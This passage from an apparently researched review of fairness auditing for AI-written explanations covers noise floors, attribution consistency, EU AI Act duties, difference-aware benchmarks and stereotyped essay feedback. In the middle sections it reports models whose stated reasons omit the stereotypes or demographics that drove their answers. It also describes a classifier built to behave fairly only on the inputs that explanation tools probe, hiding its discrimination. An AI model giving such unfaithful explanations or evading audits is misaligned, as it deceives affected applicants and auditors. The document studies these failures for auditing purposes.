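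Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, unlike Veldanda, measured the noise floor by having the models assess unchanged transcripts again. On average, 3.8% of the answers flipped, compared with 6.8% after a gender swap. DeepSeek-R1 changed 9% of its answers on a repeat run and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed none, although both ran at temperature 0. Temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee that a study such as Veldanda's is free of random variation.

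They concluded that the effects of their edits consistently exceed this floor. The averages over all the edits do, but not every edit does. Swapping gender changed the score of the notes about strengths by 2.66 points, less than the 3.22-point change from repeating the assessment.

Edits to irrelevant details, such as the weather and the time of the call, served as an accidental baseline. They changed the score of the improvement notes by 6.9 points, about twice as much as swapping gender did. The models' output changed with almost any edit, so the effect of gender is not evidence that they are particularly sensitive to it. Both measures are also unsigned, so they cannot show whether men or women received the harsher coaching.

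The researchers added fairness instructions for eight of the models and reported mostly modest improvements, but some of the figures cannot be right as reported. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the average change in confidence is said to have fallen by 3.89 points from a starting value of 2.98, but an absolute difference cannot be negative. The starting values may come from different data.

### Equal decisions with different feature weights

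Two applicants can also receive the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for this in small neural networks that score applicants from tabular data and generate no text. They compared feature attributions, which divide responsibility for a score among the applicant's features. Written explanations, such as "the main reason was your debt", often draw on these attributions.

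Their attribution method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference applicant $b$ and moves in a straight line to the real applicant $x$. Along the way it adds up how strongly the model's score $f$ responds to each feature $j$:

$$\text{attribution}_j = (x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 f'_j(z_t)\,dt$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $b$ to $x$, and $f'_j$ is the rate at which the score changes with feature $j$. The attributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. If the real applicant scores 10 points above the reference, income might account for 7 of them and credit history for 3.

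Popoola and Sheppard matched each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the most similar finances and the same recorded outcome, such as being a good credit risk, rather than switching the applicant's gender or race. They computed both people's attributions relative to the same reference, the average of everyone who shared the first applicant's group and outcome. Otherwise, a difference between the groups' average incomes would have looked like a difference in how the model treats income.

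They then scaled both lists of attributions to length 1, as vectors $g$ and $\tilde{g}$, and calculated

$$\text{CEC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g-\tilde{g}\|_2 = \sin(\theta/2)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. CEC stands for counterfactual explanation consistency, but a higher value means less of it. The value is 0 when the features matter in the same proportions and 1 when the two lists are exact opposites.

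On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, a network without fairness constraints and five established methods for equalising outcomes all had CEC values between 0.54 and 0.56, or angles of 65 to 68 degrees. Popoola and Sheppard classified 68% to 92% of applicants as victims of hidden bias, meaning their match got the same prediction for different reasons. Adding CEC to the training loss reduced its value to 0.21 and the share of victims to 17%. Popoola and Sheppard argue that American lending law prohibits such differences in reasoning even when approval rates are equal.

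These values also include a noise floor, because the matched applicants are similar but not identical. For example, a lender might add up income and length of credit history with the same weights for everyone. One applicant has a slightly above-average income and an average history, while the match has an average income and a slightly longer history. The first applicant's score is then attributed entirely to income and the match's entirely to history. The angle between the two attributions is 90 degrees and the CEC value is 0.71, higher than any average in the study, even though the lender applies the same rule to both people. This happens because scaling the attribution lists to length 1 magnifies small differences between applicants who are close to the reference.

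The same problem appears in the study's artificial data, where the correct decision depended only on financial features unrelated to group membership. The unconstrained network learned to predict that decision almost perfectly, yet its CEC value was still 0.29, and 39% of applicants counted as victims of hidden bias. Matching each applicant with a similar person from the same group would show how much of a CEC value comes from imperfect matches.

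A low value can also come from a useless model. When the researchers trained a network on the German data with the CEC penalty but no penalty for unequal outcomes, the gap in error rates between men and women fell to exactly zero. The network had probably learned to approve everybody. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8235. Approving everyone would give the same score, because 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks, so precision would be 0.7, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235. The researchers took the zero gap as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes fair outcomes.

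### Equal explanations and real reasons

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because she is a woman, but its letter gives her debt as the reason. If the model would have approved the same application from a man, the letters for the two versions must differ, because only one reports a refusal. But an auditor who holds the decision constant, as Veldanda did, may find that the model justifies a refusal equally well for men and women, with letters that are equally long, warm and detailed and don't mention gender.

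A letter that truthfully explains a biased decision would score worse on these measures than one that conceals the bias. If gender affected the decision, a truthful explanation would have to mention it, and so would change when gender changed. Training a model to give similar explanations when only gender differs could therefore hide a biased decision instead of correcting it.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. They asked older models questions about two people, such as which one was trying to buy drugs, and gave weak evidence about each. They then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence would have changed its answer, but the models often chose the stereotyped person both times. They cited whichever evidence supported that choice and never mentioned the stereotype. Each explanation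 seemed reasonable alone, so the problem was visible only when the two were compared.

Models' explanations of hiring decisions can also omit factors that influenced them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on deciding which candidates to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably prevent this. Models also inferred demographics from details such as the candidate's college, and the resulting bias was not visible in their written reasoning. In the 2026 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues described earlier, the age labels that shifted a judge model's choices never appeared in its stated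 reasons.

Feature attributions are calculated from the model rather than taken from its own account, but they can also mislead. LIME and a related method, SHAP, test a model on altered versions of an applicant's data, and many of these look unlike any real application. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that recognised such artificial inputs. It discriminated against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs, so the explanations hid the discrimination. In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard use the term "fairwashing" for constructing explanations that make an unfair model look fair, and they conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model is fair.

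They also propose a general condition for fair explanations. If $E(X)$ is the explanation for an applicant with features $X$, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the task, then

$$P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a) = P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

Applicants with the same relevant features should get explanations drawn from the same distribution, whatever their group. A lender could meet this condition by sending everyone the same meaningless letter, so a separate requirement that explanations be true is needed. Even accurate feature attributions that are equal across groups may not be enough, because one group may be less able to understand or act on them.

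An auditor can check whether explanations leave out reasons by having the model make the decision as well as explain it. Suppose swapping gender changes the decision for 60 of 1,000 applicants, while a paraphrase of the same size changes it for 20. Gender then appears to have an effect beyond that of rewording. If only one of the 60 pairs of letters mentions gender, the letters omit an influence on at least some of the decisions. The auditor cannot tell which, because some of the 60 would have changed after any edit.

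### European law on explanations

Veldanda presents the study as a way to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and reads Article 13 as requiring explanations that let people understand and contest decisions. But the article requires providers of high-risk systems to make those systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

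Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an affected person the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

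A fluent letter that omits the reason for a refusal would be a poor answer to such a request, even if it closely matched the letters other groups received. Neither article limits differences in length, tone or detail between groups, so a high counterfactual distance does not in itself breach either one. A high distance could still matter under separate laws against discrimination, or if it left one group without a meaningful explanation.

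Veldanda expected full enforcement to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement may not cover Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13.

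## When different text is appropriate

The distances described so far treat identical text as ideal, which is appropriate only if the protected attribute does not affect what the reader needs to know.

### A blood test, a film and a refused loan

Suppose a system writes letters explaining blood test results to patients, and one patient's haemoglobin is 12.5 grams per decilitre. By the World Health Organization's thresholds, this is anaemia in a man but normal in a woman who isn't pregnant. When an auditor switches the patient's sex from male to female, the letter should change from recommending further tests to saying the result is normal, so if the two letters are the same, one of them is wrong.

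Explanations of film recommendations should differ between people with different tastes, so if men and women on a site like different films, a demographic parity difference above zero may be harmless. But if an auditor changes a user's gender and keeps the same viewing history, the explanation should stay the same, because the history is much better evidence of taste than gender is.

New users with no history are a harder case, because gender may be the only evidence of their taste. Kantharuban and colleagues found it difficult to separate personalisation from bias. Chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity deliberately or revealed it unintentionally. The researchers argue that chatbots should tell users when identity has influenced a recommendation, which would let users reject a wrong assumption.

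A letter refusing a loan should not depend on the applicant's sex or tastes. Two applicants with the same debts and missed payments should get the same reasons in the same detail, with only names and pronouns changed. A distance between their letters that is clearly above both the noise floor and the paraphrase baseline is a warning sign.

### Feedback on the same essay for different students

In school feedback, a teacher may have good reason to explain more grammar to a student who is learning English, but not to a student just because she is Hispanic. Du and colleagues measured how much essay feedback changed with gender. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, looked at which words changed and for which students.

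The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, gave feedback on each essay without any description of the student, and again with one added sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." The researchers looked for words that were significantly more common under one description than another. They kept the 20 or so strongest words that appeared in more than one model's results. The table gives a few examples.

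| Student described as | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | spelling, error, unclear | compelling, potential, exploring |
| English learner | No description | vocabulary, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning-disabled | No description | great, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love | structure, formal, nuanced |
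| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic | White | English, family, cultural | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Asian | White | respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague |
| Female | Male | love, feel, empathy | explain, data, claim |

To measure the shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the feedback's words came from each list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. Words typical of feedback for Black students made up 1.0% of the feedback when the student was not described. Describing the student as Black raised this share by 1.9 percentage points, while describing the student as White raised it by 0.4, so most of the increase came from the particular race rather than from the mention of race. The corresponding share rose 3.8 points from 4.9% for English learners and 0.6 points from 6.1% for girls.

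These increases are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. Only 24% to 38% of the words in the race and gender lists were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation, although many of the other words were near-synonyms. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan.

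Tan and colleagues consider much of this adaptation harmful because praise and comments on language replaced comments on ideas and evidence. A student who gets only praise doesn't learn what to improve. Earlier research had found that teachers, especially white teachers, often overpraise minority students and withhold criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist.

The evidence that the feedback assumed weak English is clearest for Hispanic students. Seven of the 19 words on their list, including "English", "vocabulary" and "verb", are also on the list for English learners, even though the same essays were also attributed to White students. The researchers say the feedback assumed weak English in Black students too, but in their lists "grammar" and "spelling" appear more often in feedback for White students. No students used the feedback, so the harm to learning is inferred from the research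 on teachers.

Tan and colleagues think some adaptation of feedback may be better than ignoring students' circumstances, provided that developers say openly how the feedback adapts and why. In their prompt, they asked the models for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which may have led the models to treat race as a need.

### Rewarding justified differences

A fairness test could reward different text for different groups when the difference is appropriate. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating every group alike. A model could score well on those 32 while falsely stating, for example, that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

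The study's eight benchmarks each contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half. Four benchmarks test facts, including American law. One legal question describes a clothes shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four benchmarks test values. One asks whether a Lakota tribal member, a white American or neither should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

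Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and $W$ the number on which it picks out a group when it should treat them alike. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on the second measure. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware, although by counterfactual distance it would be perfectly fair. A model that always picks one of the two groups at random scores 0.50 on DiffAware and 0.33 on the second measure, so the second measure is needed to penalise indiscriminate distinctions.

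Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case, even on factual questions. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it said that neither sex was.

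Newer models show the same effect. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four benchmarks about values on ten models. They also tried a two-step prompt, where the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The first figure in each cell is DiffAware, the percentage of correct answers when the groups should be distinguished. The second is the percentage of correct answers when they should be treated alike, calculated from the published accuracy.

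| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Told to be unbiased | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17 / 97 | 0 / 98 | 42 / 96 |
| Offensive phrases | 27 / 92 | 9 / 96 | 44 / 94 |
| Affirmative action | 77 / 44 | 5 / 100 | 90 / 14 |
| Cultural appropriation | 40 / 96 | 2 / 100 | 56 / 65 |

Telling the model to be unbiased made it treat groups alike almost everywhere. The two-step prompt helped on the first two benchmarks, but on affirmative action it mostly made the model distinguish between groups whether or not it should. In the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of those questions, when it actually mattered in half. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use.

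The scores also depend on the format of the question. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats. They varied how the answer choices were labelled and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. In the median case, format accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's DiffAware. The rest was random variation between runs, so the 90% doesn't measure the size of the changes, but format changed the scores enough to reorder the models drastically.

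A correct distinction can also come with a bad explanation. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Catholic diocese that wants to hire a Catholic as director of religious education. Before training, the model wrongly said that only qualifications should count. After training, it correctly accepted the preference but justified it by saying that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The paper calls this harm drift, where decisions become more accurate while the reasons become more harmful. Retraining Llama 3 8B on safer explanations for the affected cases reduced the number of such cases by 73% and kept the gain in accuracy. Auditors therefore have to score the explanation separately from the decision.

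### The dispute over which differences are justified

In the benchmark's affirmative action questions, the answer scored as correct is to make extra efforts for Black Americans in occupations where they are underrepresented. A person who opposes affirmative action on principle would get all of these questions wrong, even if they knew which groups were underrepresented. A low score can therefore mean that a model fails to identify a relevant difference or that its answers reflect a different judgment about what to do.

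Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people can contest the values in these four benchmarks. They advise users to choose the benchmarks that match their own values and not to average the scores. They also point out that measures of sameness depend on values. By DiscrimEval's standard, for example, people should be equally willing to date someone of any age or gender, which few would accept as a rule.

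A judgement about one attribute may not apply to another. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) criticises researchers for measuring racism, sexism, ageism and discrimination against disabled people in the same way, although these have different histories and cause different harms. The eight benchmarks have a similar weakness, because each reports one score for questions about several attributes. They also contain no medical questions, where the case for treating groups differently is often easiest to make.

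### Levelling down

Even when a difference is unjustified, removing it doesn't necessarily help anyone. Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it detects 90% of future cases in white patients and 70% in Black patients, and that adjusting it can raise the rate for Black patients only to 80% before false alarms become too common. Lowering the rate for white patients to 80% would then close the gap, but it would miss more cancers in white patients without helping Black patients.

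Fairness measures permit this because they require equal rates but don't specify how high the rates should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate system that satisfies the measure. Changing the predictions the system is least sure of, upwards in one group and downwards in the other, equalises the rates with the least loss of accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues enforced three fairness measures with the standard toolkit Fairlearn, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one each time.

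A hypothetical lender measures the average number of specific reasons in its refusal letters. A gap between groups in that average can close if everyone gets a short, generic letter.

| System | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Generic letter for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Women's letters improved | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both improved | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Ranked by the gap alone, the generic letter ties with the third system and beats the fourth, although it is the worst for both groups. Counterfactual distances have the same flaw, and Huang's models reduced their distances partly by writing less relevant text. An auditor should therefore report each group's average quality alongside every distance, both before and after any attempt to reduce that distance.

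Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they would see some good even in the generic letter. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. Levelling down is especially hard to defend for explanations because they are not scarce. A lender with limited money may have to refuse some men to approve more women, but it can give women more reasons without giving men fewer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level. A minimum average of four reasons would rule out the first two systems in the table and allow the other two. COFFEE's weight $\eta$ can favour improving the worse explanations, but it doesn't set a minimum. A minimum doesn't replace measuring the gap between groups, since a lender could meet it by giving women four reasons and men ten.

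### Ways to decide what may vary

The law is one guide to when different text is appropriate. A member of Wang and Phan's team with legal training collected the scenarios for their legal benchmark from American case law, 66 for each kind of question. Legal standards are public and binding, and can settle a case such as the hijab. But they vary between countries and over time, and this benchmark reflects American law at the end of 2024. The law also permits some distinctions that many people consider wrong, and it rarely covers the tone or detail of a letter.

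Another option is to ask people what they want. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 American crowdworkers whether suggested replies to messages should adapt to the sender's name, family role, country, dialect or writing style. The crowdworkers were more willing to accept adaptation to style than to names. Supporters wanted replies to follow social norms and respect cultural differences, while opponents worried about stereotypes and false assumptions, or thought adaptation was unnecessary.

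Opinions on dialect were polarised, with similar shares answering "always" and "never". Participants who spoke African American English were more likely to want at least some adaptation, but there were only 14 of them, so a simple majority vote could overrule the people most affected. Participants also didn't always know enough to judge, as one comment shows: "I don't know much about Serbia but I think it's cold there."

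An auditor can also measure only chosen qualities and let everything else vary. Sicilia and Alikhani did this when they compared error rates instead of words. For the blood test, the auditor could score each letter on whether it interprets the result correctly for that patient's sex. The man's and the woman's letters can then differ completely and still score the same. For the essays, the auditor could require the same number of comments on argument and evidence for every group, but allow extra vocabulary help for English learners.

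This still requires a judgement about what may vary, but it makes that judgement explicit, and the auditor can base it on the law or on what readers say they need. However, counting only comments on argument and evidence would not reveal that the models said they loved girls' work more often than boys' work.
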